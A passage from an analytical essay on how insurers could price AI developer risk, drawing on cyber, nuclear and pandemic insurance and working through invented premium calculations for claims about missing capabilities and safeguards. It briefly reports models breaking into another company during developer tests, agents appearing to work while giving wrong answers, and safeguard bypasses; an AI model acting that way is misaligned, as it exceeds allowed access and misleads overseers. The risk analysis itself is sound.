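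To estimate how often incidents occur, insurers must divide the incident count by the amount of use. Fifty incidents would be far more worrying among a thousand deployments than among a million. Public databases also miss failures that nobody notices. Trout and colleagues think such failures are common with AI agents because an agent can appear to work normally while producing plausible wrong answers.

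Trout and colleagues list what a good database would record, including the model version, the type of harm, the estimated loss and the root cause. The list has no separate entry for the developer's earlier claims about the model. Insurers interested in the two safety claims would want one so they could count how often each kind turned out to be false. They would also want records of failed attacks and near misses, which developers have little reason to publish.

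No insurer will see enough cases on its own. According to Trout and colleagues, American law lets insurers pool claims data, but competitors prefer to keep theirs private. Cyber insurers faced the same problem, and major ones did not form a data-sharing company, CyberAcuView, until 2021.

### Causal models and expert judgement

A causal model breaks a loss into steps and estimates each one. Insurers already use such models for hurricanes. For the hospital lawsuit, the underwriter might assume ten serious attempts a year to use the model against a hospital, a 5 per cent chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, a 10 per cent chance that the attack then does serious damage, and a 20 per cent chance that the hospital traces it to the developer and wins in court. Multiplying these gives 0.01, the 1 in 100 used in the example.

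In this method, each safety claim affects a particular number. Better safeguards reduce the 5 per cent. If the model cannot help with the attack, its contribution to the damage falls to almost nothing, and so does the result. But errors multiply too. If each of the three percentages should be twice as high, the yearly chance is 8 in 100. Hurricane modellers can check their work against weather records and physics, but nobody has comparable records for estimating how many criminals will try a new model.

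Many of the inputs therefore come from experts, who can misjudge AI badly. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but the gap suggests that some underwriters overestimate how well their policyholders manage AI risk.

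Specialists also have trouble forecasting AI capabilities. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March METR had estimated about 12 hours (95 per cent interval 5.3 to 66 hours) for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already felt much too conservative.

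METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to Cotra's original forecast, though the comparison is rough because METR had added harder tasks in the meantime. An insurer could still have used the forecast sensibly by considering the whole range instead of the middle. Cotra put the 20th percentile at about 15 hours and the 80th at about 40.

### Test scores in place of claims

Trout and colleagues want insurers to set prices using test scores, which they call "quasi-actuarial data". Testing a system under normal conditions gives an estimate of how often it fails, and deliberately attacking it shows how bad a failure can be. Unlike an industry average, the results describe one system as it is now.

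The idea works best for small, frequent losses. If a shop's refund agent wrongly pays out in 3 of every 1,000 test conversations and will handle 200,000 conversations in the year, the insurer can expect about 600 wrong refunds, or $30,000 at $50 each. The estimate could be wrong if real customers behave differently from the testers, but the shop's accounts would show the error within a month.

A test of hacking skill gives the insurer much less information, because it covers only one step in the causal chain. It may show that a model takes over one network in four, but not how many criminals will try, how well real hospitals defend themselves or who will sue.

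An insurer with few recorded losses can still order more tests. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a model succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 attempts with no successes. These would cost about $500,000 at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy. But more runs would not correct for weak elicitation, because it would affect all of them.

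Scores work in other kinds of insurance partly because insurers can compare them with losses. American property insurers use a score from 0 to 105.5 for each community's fire protection. The score descends from a 1915 schedule, so insurers have had more than a century of fires to compare it with. Malpractice insurers and American anaesthetists used past claims to identify safer practices, then gave doctors who adopted them discounts of 15 to 25 per cent. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues report that the claims project is widely regarded as a major cause.

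No known published study has matched AI test scores with insurance claims. The nearest evidence compares test scores with real work and suggests that high scores carry over only partly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including two that lead Epoch's own index of capabilities.

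In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report from internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 and 41 times as long as the reported lengths. Naam examined extrapolations from other test scores, not METR's direct measurements, so insurers should not use the ratios to correct METR's figures. But the ratios show how wrong an insurer could be if it converted one kind of score into another and then into real-world performance.

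METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work and that agents did worse on messier ones. It also says METR does not publish a horizon for 99 per cent success because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Insurers often care about failures much rarer than 1 in 100.

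To fill the gap, insurers would have to record each policyholder's scores when cover begins, note the exact system and how much it is used, and follow the claims for several years. By then, both the tests and the models would have changed. A finding about a method of testing might therefore stay useful longer than one about a particular score. For example, insurers might find that policyholders who hired outsiders to attack their systems had fewer claims.

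For now, insurers can more easily base premiums on factors such as a company's size and the sector it sells to. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, accepts that frontier AI policies may depend on such crude measures but argues that they can still keep payouts in line with premiums. Neither safety claim would earn a discount under such pricing. An insurer could still make a safeguard a condition of cover, as cyber insurers do when they require a second login step.

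### What nuclear insurers managed with little data

Nuclear insurers also had to price catastrophes with few past losses. American insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), after the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required plants to carry cover. ANI inspects the sites it insures and uses the findings to set an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a site's base premium. Trout and colleagues say that nuclear insurers' engineering reports have led to premium differences of up to about 40 per cent. With a 40 per cent difference, the best site would pay $120,000 if the worst paid $200,000.

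Trout reports that the factor correlates with reports by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and with a safety index kept by the industry's own institute. This suggests that separate groups of inspectors agree on which plants are well run, but there have been too few meltdowns to check whether better-rated plants have fewer of them.

A 1981 study worked backwards from nuclear insurers' premiums and found that they implied an accident serious enough to damage the reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years. The government's Rasmussen Report of 1975 had estimated once in 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that is an average of one accident every four years by the insurers' estimate, compared with one every 200 years by the government's. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual events showed that the insurers had been closer.

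The Rasmussen Report used a causal model that multiplied the probabilities of equipment failures along many paths to an accident. An insurer that relied on the report would have charged about a fiftieth of what the insurers' own estimate implied, even if it had graded every site perfectly. A 40 per cent difference between sites is minor next to an error that large. An AI insurer could likewise rank its applicants correctly and still lose heavily if its basic estimate for the whole industry was too low.

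The evidence for the insurers' success has limits. Since a premium covers more than the expected loss, a probability calculated from it can be too high. In the hospital example, dividing the $200,000 premium by the $10 million limit gives 2 per cent, twice what the underwriter believed. Loading on that scale could explain part of a fiftyfold gap, but not all of it. The study also appeared two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which may have influenced the premiums it used, although Trout and colleagues date the accurate pricing to at least the 1970s.

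ANI also had protections that an AI insurer may lack. Policy limits capped its losses, and after inflation its maximum cover has barely grown since 1957. As the only pool of its kind, it could recover from a bad year through decades of later premiums. Reactors also change slowly, so an inspector's findings about a reactor stay useful for much longer than findings about an AI agent. Trout and colleagues put the cycle of development, use and learning at about 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for AI agents.

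The nuclear precedent applies better to safeguards than to claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. ANI's inspectors assess how well a site controls a danger that everyone agrees is present. They do not have to decide whether a reactor can melt down, so their record offers little help in judging an applicant's claim that the danger does not exist.

### The pandemic and Trout's rule

Trout finds that life insurers came through COVID-19 fairly well. They plan for pandemics using data on past epidemics, and European rules require them to hold capital for the extra deaths. Business-interruption insurers, who pay companies for income lost when they cannot operate, took heavy losses. They had not foreseen long lockdowns, and many believed that their policies excluded pandemics, until courts ruled otherwise.

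From these and other cases, Trout concludes that insurers can competently price "known unknowns", risks they recognise but cannot measure exactly, but fail badly with "unknown unknowns", risks they never considered. That would be encouraging for AI, because insurers already recognise many of its dangers. Trout's employer, AIUC, would benefit from this conclusion, though it did not fund the research.

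The rule fits the life insurers well, but it fits the business-interruption insurers less well, because those who thought they had excluded pandemics must have known that pandemics were possible. Their mistake was partly in the wording of their contracts, which failed to exclude a risk they had recognised. Many insurers with silent AI exposure could be in the same position.

The categories are also easy to adjust after losses occur. Cyber insurers suffered unexpectedly high losses in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to an unforeseen effect of the pandemic rather than a failure to price cyber risk. Trout may be right, but if every bad result counts as an unknown unknown, no result could contradict the rule. A fairer test would classify the risks before losses occurred.

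Most of Trout's evidence is also about whole lines of insurance, while a discount for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability depends on pricing each customer accurately. An insurer can collect enough premium in total while charging individual customers the wrong amounts, and Trout says that good overall results for cyber insurance are little evidence of how well insurers price each policy. Of Trout's examples, only nuclear insurance provides much evidence of accurate pricing for individual customers, and it involved regular inspections of a slow-changing technology.

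Insurers probably have little chance of pricing a risk they have not thought of, which is a weaker version of the rule. Every AI underwriter considers misuse by criminal customers, but some may not have considered that a model could break into another company during its developer's own tests until OpenAI's models did so in July 2026. Neither safety claim would have helped them notice this risk, because a developer can prove that its model cannot perform one named task, or that its filters stop one named kind of request, and still cause a loss that nobody had considered.

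## How cyber insurers turned security controls into premiums

Cyber insurance covers losses from hacking, data theft and computer failures. Its underwriters faced much the same difficulties as AI underwriters do now. They had few past claims, attackers kept changing their methods, and applicants knew far more about their own systems than any insurer could. Even so, many cyber insurers varied their prices with a customer's security. Their experience is the best available guide to what happens when an insurer charges customers less for having a safeguard.

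### One hospital's premium

American insurers that sell in the regulated market must file their policy wordings, questionnaires and rate schedules with state regulators. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 of these filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, covering 2007 to 2017, and found 69 distinct rate schedules. Nineteen charged a flat rate, though four of these adjusted it for broad hazard groups. Another 11 adjusted a base rate for factors such as industry and policy limit. The other 39 also adjusted for the applicant's answers to questions about security.

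In slides with the same title, Romanosky and colleagues reproduce an example of flat pricing, in which every small business paid the same regardless of its security. The insurer put the yearly chance of a computer attack at 0.20 per cent and the average cost at $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60. It charged $153, of which 35 per cent was profit.

The slides also reproduce tables for the more detailed method. The tables may come from more than one insurer's filing, so the calculation below illustrates the method and is not a real quote. The applicant is the hospital from the earlier example, which has $200 million in assets and wants its own cyber policy with a $10 million limit.

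| Step | Factor | Premium so far |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate for assets of $100–250 million | – | $7,000 |
| Limit of $10 million instead of $1 million | × 4.786 | $33,502 |
| Medical and healthcare services | × 1.20 | $40,202 |
| Best rating for its security policy | × 0.80 | $32,162 |
| Worst rating for its security policy, in place of the best | × 1.20 | $48,243 |

The limit factor is well below ten because most losses fall far short of the maximum. The security rating depends on whether the hospital has a written information security policy and whether it reviews that policy at least once a year. Two yeses give a factor of 0.80 to 0.90, one gives 0.95 to 1.05, and none gives 1.10 to 1.20. The underwriter chooses the exact figure within the range, so even for a hospital with two yeses, the premium can vary by up to $4,020.

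The worst security rating costs the hospital 50 per cent more than the best. Size has a much larger effect, since the base rate rises from $5,000 for the smallest firms to $45,000 for the largest in the table. The industry factor can offset most of the security rating's effect on the premium. An accounting firm of the same size, with an industry factor of 0.85, would pay $34,172 with the worst rating, only about $2,000 more than the hospital would pay with the best.

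The filings contain little evidence for any of these multipliers. Romanosky and colleagues found explanations of the rates in 56 filings. Several insurers had based their prices on competitors' rates. One had received no claims in three years, and another used ten years of loss trends from fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage benefit plans. A factor of 0.80 was therefore mostly an underwriter's opinion of how much a security policy was worth. An AI insurer could already file similar multipliers for safeguards without good evidence that they were accurate.

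### From questionnaires to scans

Cyber insurers first learned about a customer's security through questionnaires. Romanosky and colleagues compared 34 of them, which had a median of 26 questions and in some cases almost 70. The questions focused on the type and amount of sensitive data the applicant held. Few asked about the applicant's network layout, and only one asked how much the applicant spent on security. Most questions about written policies asked whether a policy existed, not what it required.

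A true answer on a cyber insurance application form can still mislead. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) gives the example of a company that truthfully says it uses multi-factor authentication (a second login step, such as a code from a phone) but has forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Answers can also be false, and in 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel International Control Services' policy over the company's answers about multi-factor authentication.

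Over the past decade, insurers have added automated "outside-in" scans, which check a company's internet-facing computers for weaknesses such as outdated software. Trout and colleagues report that a scan takes minutes, and that cloud companies, which already hold many of their customers' security settings, now share some of them with insurers. The lower cost of assessing applicants has let insurers sell more policies to small and medium-sized businesses. Large companies with complicated risks still go through a fuller review.

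Some insurers keep scanning after selling the policy and warn the customer when a new weakness appears. This corrects for the questionnaire, which describes the company on only one day of the year.

Scan results do seem to be related to losses. Bitsight's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* describes a study in which Marsh McLennan, a large insurance broker and consultancy, compared security data for thousands of organisations that had suffered incidents with data for others that had not, and found a statistically significant correlation between the data and incidents. Bitsight benefits from this finding because it sells these security ratings, and a correlation can be statistically significant but too weak to justify a large discount. An outside scan also cannot show whether a company's backups work or whether its staff would fall for a fraudulent email.

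### How ransomware made a second login step compulsory

Two-factor authentication was one of the less common topics in the questionnaires from 2007 to 2017. It became a standard requirement after insurers lost heavily to ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that insurers had not anticipated the surge in claims in 2019 and 2020, and that they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Toolkit* (2023) puts the American market, excluding surplus-lines policies, at $4.6 billion in 2021, more than twice its size in 2019. Because prices rose so steeply, total premiums could have doubled without many new customers.

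Trout and colleagues attribute the timing to competition. While cyber insurance was profitable, an underwriter who insisted on a second login step risked losing the customer to a rival who did not. After the losses, insurers had more power to insist. They also think an earlier agreement on minimum controls might have reduced the surge, which is plausible but can't be tested directly.

Insurers could have offered a discount for the control instead of requiring it. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers routinely give discounts of up to 25 per cent for excellent security. A 25 per cent discount on the hospital's $40,202 premium would save it about $10,000 a year, which might pay for part of a security project.

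For smaller firms, a discount may be too small to justify buying a security control. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) combines California rate filings with estimates of losses and of what controls cost. It gives information firms a 1.5 per cent yearly chance of a data breach and a median loss of $170,000, which works out to about $2,550 a year. It also uses an estimate that a firewall costs $2,960 and reduces losses by 80 per cent. The firewall would then save about $2,040 a year, so a discount equal to the whole saving would still be less than the firewall's cost. The true saving is probably larger, because a few very expensive breaches raise the average loss above the median. But a firm that cannot get insurance without a firewall has a much stronger reason to buy one than a firm offered a $2,040 discount.

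Discounts are least practical on the smallest policies. In *Insurance vs Digital Harm*, Jain, Hrle and Woods studied 50 home and personal cyber policies in the United States and Britain. The median cyber policy cost $99 a year, and they found no evidence of discounts for antivirus software or multi-factor authentication. A 25% discount would be worth about $25, less than it would cost an insurer to check that the customer used these controls. AI insurers have the same problem on a larger scale, since even a basic outside audit costs more than the developer's $200,000 premium.

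### Evidence on which controls reduce losses

Security companies hold plenty of data on whether individual controls work. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied commercial accounts at Microsoft, where they worked. They took a large set of users whose accounts showed suspicious activity, reviewed accounts by hand, and compared those with and without multi-factor authentication. Accounts with it were much safer, including those whose passwords had leaked. Dedicated apps worked better than codes sent by text message. (Microsoft makes one of those apps.)

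An insurer needs to know how many claims the control prevents. A control that stops almost all attacks on the accounts it protects may prevent a much smaller share of a company's insurance claims. If a company protects 990 of its 1,000 accounts, an attacker may still get in through one of the other ten. Attackers can also get in through a software flaw without logging in.

Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* comes closer to what insurers need. Researchers matched the company's records of cyber events with hundreds of self-assessment questionnaires that businesses had completed for Marsh, its insurance-broking business. They could then compare how often events happened to businesses with and without each of 12 controls, including tested backups, staff training and multi-factor authentication.

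Computer Weekly's *Prioritise automated hardening over traditional cyber controls, says report* lists the three tools that insurers had most often required: multi-factor authentication, software that watches individual computers for attacks, and tight management of administrators' accounts. But automated hardening, in which software applies secure settings across a company's machines, reduced the chance of a cyber event more than any other control, and by a wide margin, according to Marsh McLennan (2023). Insurers may therefore have spent years asking first about controls that were not the most effective.

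Marsh McLennan's later research found smaller differences. Shapefin's *Marsh McLennan Research Finds Cyber Incident Response Planning Reduces Breach Likelihood* reports that organisations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13 per cent less likely to have a serious cyber event. According to TechIntelPro, phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, which works even if a fake login page tricks an employee, reduced the likelihood of a breach by 9 per cent compared with the standard kind.

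The 13 per cent is hard to interpret. A rehearsal prepares staff to respond after an attacker has got in, so it is not obvious why it would keep attackers out. Careful companies may be more likely both to hold rehearsals and to take many other measures that do keep attackers out.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 100 careful firms each have a 2 per cent yearly chance of a serious attack, and 100 careless firms each have a 4 per cent chance. Rehearsals don't change these chances, but 80 of the careful firms hold them and only 20 of the careless ones do. Together, the 100 firms that rehearse can expect 2.4 attacks a year, and the other 100 can expect 3.6. A researcher would find a third fewer attacks among firms that rehearse, even though rehearsing prevented none.

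An insurer can still use that finding to set prices, because rehearsals help it recognise careful firms. Making rehearsals compulsory would be a mistake, because careless firms would then hold them too, losses would stay the same, and the insurer could no longer use rehearsals to identify careful firms. AI insurers could make the same mistake. If developers that hire outside testers have fewer claims, the testing may have prevented losses, or careful developers may be more likely to hire testers.

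A trial that assigned the control at random would separate the two explanations, but few companies would agree to go without a login control for research. Insurers could more easily follow the same customers before and after a requirement begins, and compare them with customers of insurers that had not yet introduced it.

### Good and bad insurers

Insurers that are better at judging and improving their customers' security should have lower loss ratios, meaning they pay out a smaller share of their premiums in claims. Trout and colleagues looked for this pattern in data that American state regulators collect from the 20 largest cyber insurance groups. The quarter of insurers with the lowest loss ratios consistently did more than 20 per cent better than the market. The gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware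 claims rose. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that disciplined underwriting and help with security lead to fewer and smaller claims.

The gap could have widened even if no insurer had become better or worse than its rivals, so the widening is only limited evidence that any did. If every insurer's loss ratio had risen by 40 per cent in 2020, a gap of 53 points would have grown to 74.

Luck also creates a gap. Trout and colleagues define the top quarter as the groups with the lowest loss ratios, which is only five of the 20 groups. In any one year, some groups will be there because their customers happened to escape a large attack. Insurance Services Office (2017) reported an overall loss ratio of 54 per cent for 128 cyber insurers, but individual insurers ranged from zero to 1,524 per cent. For stand-alone policies, the ten largest insurers had a loss ratio of 49 per cent and the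 rest had 83 per cent. The large insurers may have been more skilled, but they could also have been charging higher prices or serving safer industries.

Skill would be a more convincing explanation if the same insurers stayed near the top year after year. Trout and colleagues offer some support, citing low reported loss ratios at Beazley and Corvus, two specialists that combine insurance with security services. They also cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose by about 70 per cent over four years among insured firms, compared with 250 per cent across the economy. Part of that difference could come from insurers turning away firms with poor security.

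### NotPetya and silent cyber

In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and destroyed their data. Trout puts the insured losses at $3 billion. Yet the American cyber market's loss ratio that year was 32.4 per cent, lower than in previous years, and premiums stayed stable until 2019. Trout concludes that insurers had successfully priced in attacks on this scale.

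The figures suggest instead that most of the $3 billion fell on insurers outside the United States or on other kinds of policy. Romanosky and colleagues put total American cyber premiums at about $2 billion a year in this period. A loss ratio of 32.4 per cent on that sum comes to about $650 million in claims from every kind of cyber incident.

Much of the insured losses from the NotPetya attack fell on property insurance. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under property policies that did not clearly exclude damage from malicious software. Insurers call such unplanned exposure "silent cyber", and the term "silent AI" comes from it. Merck's insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded hostile or warlike acts and Western governments had blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. New Jersey courts ruled that the exclusion did not apply to this attack, and Merck settled with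 its remaining insurers in January 2024.

More than half of the cyber policies that Romanosky and colleagues read also excluded claims related to war, military action or terrorism. Cyber insurers have since added exclusions for attacks by states and attacks on critical infrastructure. Trout and colleagues say insurers often did this after bitter experience.

NotPetya is therefore weak evidence of how well cyber insurers priced a catastrophe, because they did not pay for most of the losses. Similarly, if an AI model helped to cause a very large loss and the victims claimed under ordinary liability or property policies, the loss ratio on specialist AI policies might barely change. An insurer that looked only at the specialist policies could conclude that its discounts for safeguards were sound.

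### Two accounts of the same market

In 2012 the US government invited experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. It hoped that insurers would use their claims to learn which security controls worked, then reward customers who adopted them. Schwarcz and Wolff, who published a paper on the subject in August 2025, argue that this never happened. Most insurers, they say, set prices by revenue and industry, which kept the insurers solvent but gave customers little reason to improve their security. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to develop the same way.

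Schwarcz and Wolff give several reasons why insurers learned so slowly. Companies had no legal duty to report most attacks, so data on anything other than breaches of personal information was scarce. Brokers and customers pressed insurers to keep their checks light. Even an insurer's own claims files could be incomplete, because the lawyers it provides to oversee an investigation sometimes do not want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, in case the people suing obtain the record. The insurer then pays for the loss without learning whether a safeguard failed or was never there.

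Trout and colleagues accept much of this criticism. One of them, Romanosky, showed in his own research that insurers were guessing at their rates. They describe a market with isolated data and inconsistent wording, where insurance covers only 28 per cent of an insured business's losses in an average breach. But they mainly blame a failure to cooperate, which insurers could correct. Schwarcz and Wolff put more weight on the difficulty of judging a complicated computer system, which few insurers have the expertise to do.

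Neither account fits all the evidence. Security questions appeared in 39 of the 69 rate schedules, too many for most insurers to have priced only by revenue and industry. But a multiplier that depends on having a written policy gives a company a reason to write one, not to follow it. The optimistic account better explains how a second login step went from a rare question to a common requirement within a few years. It is less convincing on the ransomware surge, which Trout blames on the pandemic. Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge to 2019 and 2020, and the first lockdowns outside China came only in 2020.

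The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Cyber insurers have mostly made money. There is moderate evidence that some of them select safer customers than others do, and weaker evidence that they have made customers safer. For an AI developer hoping for a discount, the ability to select safer customers matters most, because an insurer that can recognise a safer applicant can charge it less even if insurance does not improve anyone's behaviour.

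Schwarcz and Wolff think only regulation will change how AI companies protect their models, and they want regulators to require incident reports and tests early. Trout and colleagues also ask governments to make developers disclose severe AI incidents, but they expect insurers to do much of the remaining work of getting developers to protect their models.

### Controls, exposures and the two AI claims

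Behavioural safeguards resemble security controls because both make a loss less likely without removing the danger. A classifier that blocks requests for help with hacking protects a developer in roughly the way a second login step protects the hospital.

The claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability is closer to a fact about exposure, or what a business has that could lead to a loss, than to a security control. Cyber insurers price exposure and controls separately. A premium formula from California that Romanosky and colleagues reproduce has one factor for how the applicant's data is classified and others for its security infrastructure, governance and payment-card controls. If the hospital uses an outside company for payments and stores no card numbers, thieves cannot steal card numbers from its computers, however weak its security is. The insurer can leave that source of loss out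 of the calculation. Similarly, if a developer's model truly cannot hack, an insurer could leave out the hospital's lawsuit against the developer.

An insurer can more easily check that the hospital stores no card numbers than that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability. It can read the hospital's contract with the payment company and have someone search the servers. The search might miss a forgotten copy of an old database, but the places to look are limited. A tester who wants to show that a model cannot hack has no complete list of methods to try. A model can also become more dangerous when an outsider builds better tools for it, whereas card numbers appear on a server only if somebody puts them there. An AI insurer that gave as large a discount for a missing capability as a cyber insurer gives for missing card data would be relying on much weaker evidence.

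The cheap methods that cyber insurers developed are also better suited to testing safeguards than to testing whether a capability is missing. With the developer's agreement, an insurer's testers can attack its public product from outside every month, much as a scanner repeatedly checks a company's website. They cannot test for a missing capability this way, because that requires a version of the model without safeguards.

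Businesses that deploy someone else's model could be even easier to monitor. Trout and colleagues suggest that model providers could take on a role like that of cloud companies in cyber insurance, telling insurers which version a customer uses, whether its content filter is on and how often the provider blocks its requests. An insurer could then find out within days that a customer had switched off a filter that had lowered its premium.

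There are also enough deployers for insurers to learn from their claims. Marsh McLennan needed hundreds of questionnaires to compare 12 controls, and thousands of businesses now use AI agents. A similar study of the largest developers would cover only a handful of companies, each with its own classifiers that change several times a year. Insurers may eventually be able to base a deployer's discount on claims data, but a developer's discount will have to depend on tests of its own safeguards for much longer.

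## Calculating a premium for each kind of claim

An insurer with no useful claims data on AI developers has to build a premium from test results and explicit assumptions. Trout and colleagues set out a schematic formula for doing so:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Trout's employer, AIUC, sells AI insurance and would gain if customers accepted prices based on test scores. But the formula is fairly conventional. Like the hospital's cyber premium, it multiplies a base amount by a series of factors.

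### The factors in the formula

The expected loss is the probability of an incident per unit of use, multiplied by the amount of use (the exposure) and the severity. Insurers usually judge exposure by a company's size or revenue. Trout and colleagues consider this crude, because a firm that occasionally summarises documents with a model may have the same revenue as one that runs customer-service agents across all its products. They would rather count requests to the model, or the amount of text it processes, using data from the model's provider.

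The other factors adjust the expected loss. System specification covers features that tend to go with risk, though nobody knows exactly how much each adds, such as whether an agent carries out actions or only recommends them. Sector matters because an agent's mistake in financial services can lead to regulatory action and lawsuits, while the same mistake in a shop's stock control may cost little. The accumulation loading accounts for the chance that one cause produces losses under many policies at once. Trout and colleagues consider it the most uncertain factor. They think the risk is low or manageable for now but expect it to grow quickly.

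In the hospital example, the expected loss was $100,000. Suppose the factors are 0.8 for the developer's safeguards, 1.2 for its sector and 1.25 for accumulation. Multiplying the expected loss by all three gives $120,000. For a profit margin of 20 per cent of the premium, the insurer divides this by 0.8 and charges $150,000. The formula has no separate term for expenses, so this premium would not cover the insurer's staff or brokers. If they take another 30 per cent of the premium, the insurer has to divide by 0.5 instead and charge $240,000.

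An insurer using this formula could easily count a safeguard twice. If testers attacked the public product with its filters on, the probability they report already reflects the filters, and a further discount under system specification would credit the developer for them again. The insurer therefore has to assign each safeguard to one of the two factors.

The formula also uses a single probability, which doesn't separate out the chance that the developer's claim is false. An insurer has to break that probability down to price the two safety claims.

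### Two expected losses

For a capability-absence claim, the calculation is:

Expected loss = chance that the claim is false × chance of a loss if it is false × severity

If the claim is true, this hazard costs the insurer nothing, so only the case in which it is false counts. For a claim that safeguards will hold, the calculation is:

Expected loss = number of serious attempts × chance of a loss per attempt × severity

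Both equations follow from what the claims mean, though no insurer is known to use them.

If an underwriter puts a 2 per cent chance on a capability-absence claim being false, the number measures the underwriter's own doubt, not a frequency. The model either can take over a hospital's network, as the policy defines that task, or it cannot, and the answer is the same for every attacker. The chance of a loss per attempt is a rate, because some attempts get past the safeguards and others don't, and an insurer with enough records can count them.

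### Two developers and a $100 million limit

The following figures are invented. Two developers each want a policy that pays up to $100 million if someone uses their model to attack hospitals. Developer A says its model cannot take over a hospital network. The underwriter thinks there is a 1 in 6 chance that it can, based on what similar models can do. Testers then try to elicit the capability and find nothing. Suppose such testers never report a capability that isn't there, but miss it in 10 per cent of the models that have it, perhaps because they lack a good tool.

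Of 600 developers in this position, 100 would have a capable model. The testers would catch 90 of those models and miss 10, and the 500 incapable models would all pass. Of the 510 models that passed, 10 would be capable, so the chance that Developer A's claim is false has fallen from about 17 per cent to about 2 per cent.

If the claim is false, an attacker faces only weak safeguards, because Developer A saw no need for strong ones. Suppose the annual chance of a loss that uses up the whole limit is then 25 per cent. The expected annual loss is 2 per cent × 25 per cent × $100 million, or $0.5 million.

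Developer B admits that its model can attack hospitals and relies on safeguards. The underwriter expects 100 serious attempts a year. Even without safeguards, most attempts would fail or never lead to a successful lawsuit, so each would have a 0.25 per cent chance of causing a full-limit loss, or roughly 25 per cent over the year. The safeguards stop 98 per cent of attempts. That reduces the chance of a loss to 0.005 per cent per attempt, or roughly 0.5 per cent over the year, so the expected loss is again $0.5 million.

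For one policy in one year, the insurer has a 0.5 per cent chance of paying $100 million with either developer. But Developer A's 0.5 per cent figure depends heavily on how good the testers are and on what the underwriter believed beforehand.

| Capable models that testers miss | Expected loss if the chance was 1 in 6 before testing | Expected loss if it was 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.5 million | $2.3 million |
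| 25% | $1.2 million | $5.0 million |
| 50% | $2.3 million | $8.3 million |
| No test | $4.2 million | $12.5 million |

If the testers miss half of all capable models, the chance that the claim is false is about 9 per cent instead of 2, and the expected loss is more than four times as high. Yet the report the underwriter receives could look the same in both cases, because the model failed every task.

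The underwriter's starting estimate of how likely the model is to be capable deserves as much scrutiny as the test. The insurer's expected loss is $2.3 million after a good test of a model that had an even chance of being capable, and the same after a poor test of a model that probably wasn't capable. For a small, old model with a 1 in 50 chance of being capable, the expected loss would be $0.5 million without any test.

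A new model released during the year can raise the expected loss. Suppose Developer A's policy also covers future models, and there is a 20 per cent chance that one released halfway through the year has the capability. If it does, half a year's exposure carries a 12.5 per cent chance of a $100 million loss. The new model therefore adds 20 per cent × 12.5 per cent × $100 million, or $2.5 million, to the expected loss. That is five times the expected loss for the model the testers examined, so the $0.5 million is a price for covering that version only.

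For Developer B, a published bypass would be the greater danger. Suppose one defeats the safeguards completely for 19 days, which is how long the export controls on Fable 5 lasted. About five of the year's 100 attempts would fall in that period. At 0.25 per cent each, the expected loss would be about $1.3 million, compared with $26,000 for an ordinary 19 days. The loss would probably be higher still, because more attackers would try once the method was public.

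### Measuring the two uncertain numbers

No reliable public figure is known for how often testers miss a dangerous capability. An insurer could estimate this rate by giving testers some models that it knows have the capability, without telling them which ones. Suppose they examine 20 such models and miss the capability in two. The best estimate of the miss rate is 10 per cent, but with so few models the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 32 per cent. Developer A's expected loss could then be from about $60,000 to $1.5 million. The estimated miss rate would probably also be too low, because a capability that someone has already found is likely to be easier to find again.

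The insurer can measure the share of attacks that get past Developer B's safeguards more precisely. If 20 of 1,000 independent test attacks get through, the same kind of interval runs from about 1.2 to 3.1 per cent, which puts the expected loss between about $0.3 million and $0.8 million. Another thousand attacks would narrow the interval and cost far less than finding another 20 capable models. But, as with a test of hacking skill, the insurer still has to estimate how many criminals will try and how often a lawsuit will follow.

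### What 300 failed attempts can prove

Many applicants will report a simpler result, that the model never succeeded. An insurer can use the zero-failure bound to work out how much it can infer from such a record. Engineers use this bound for components that never break during testing. In a hacking test, the insurer would count any success by the model as a failure.

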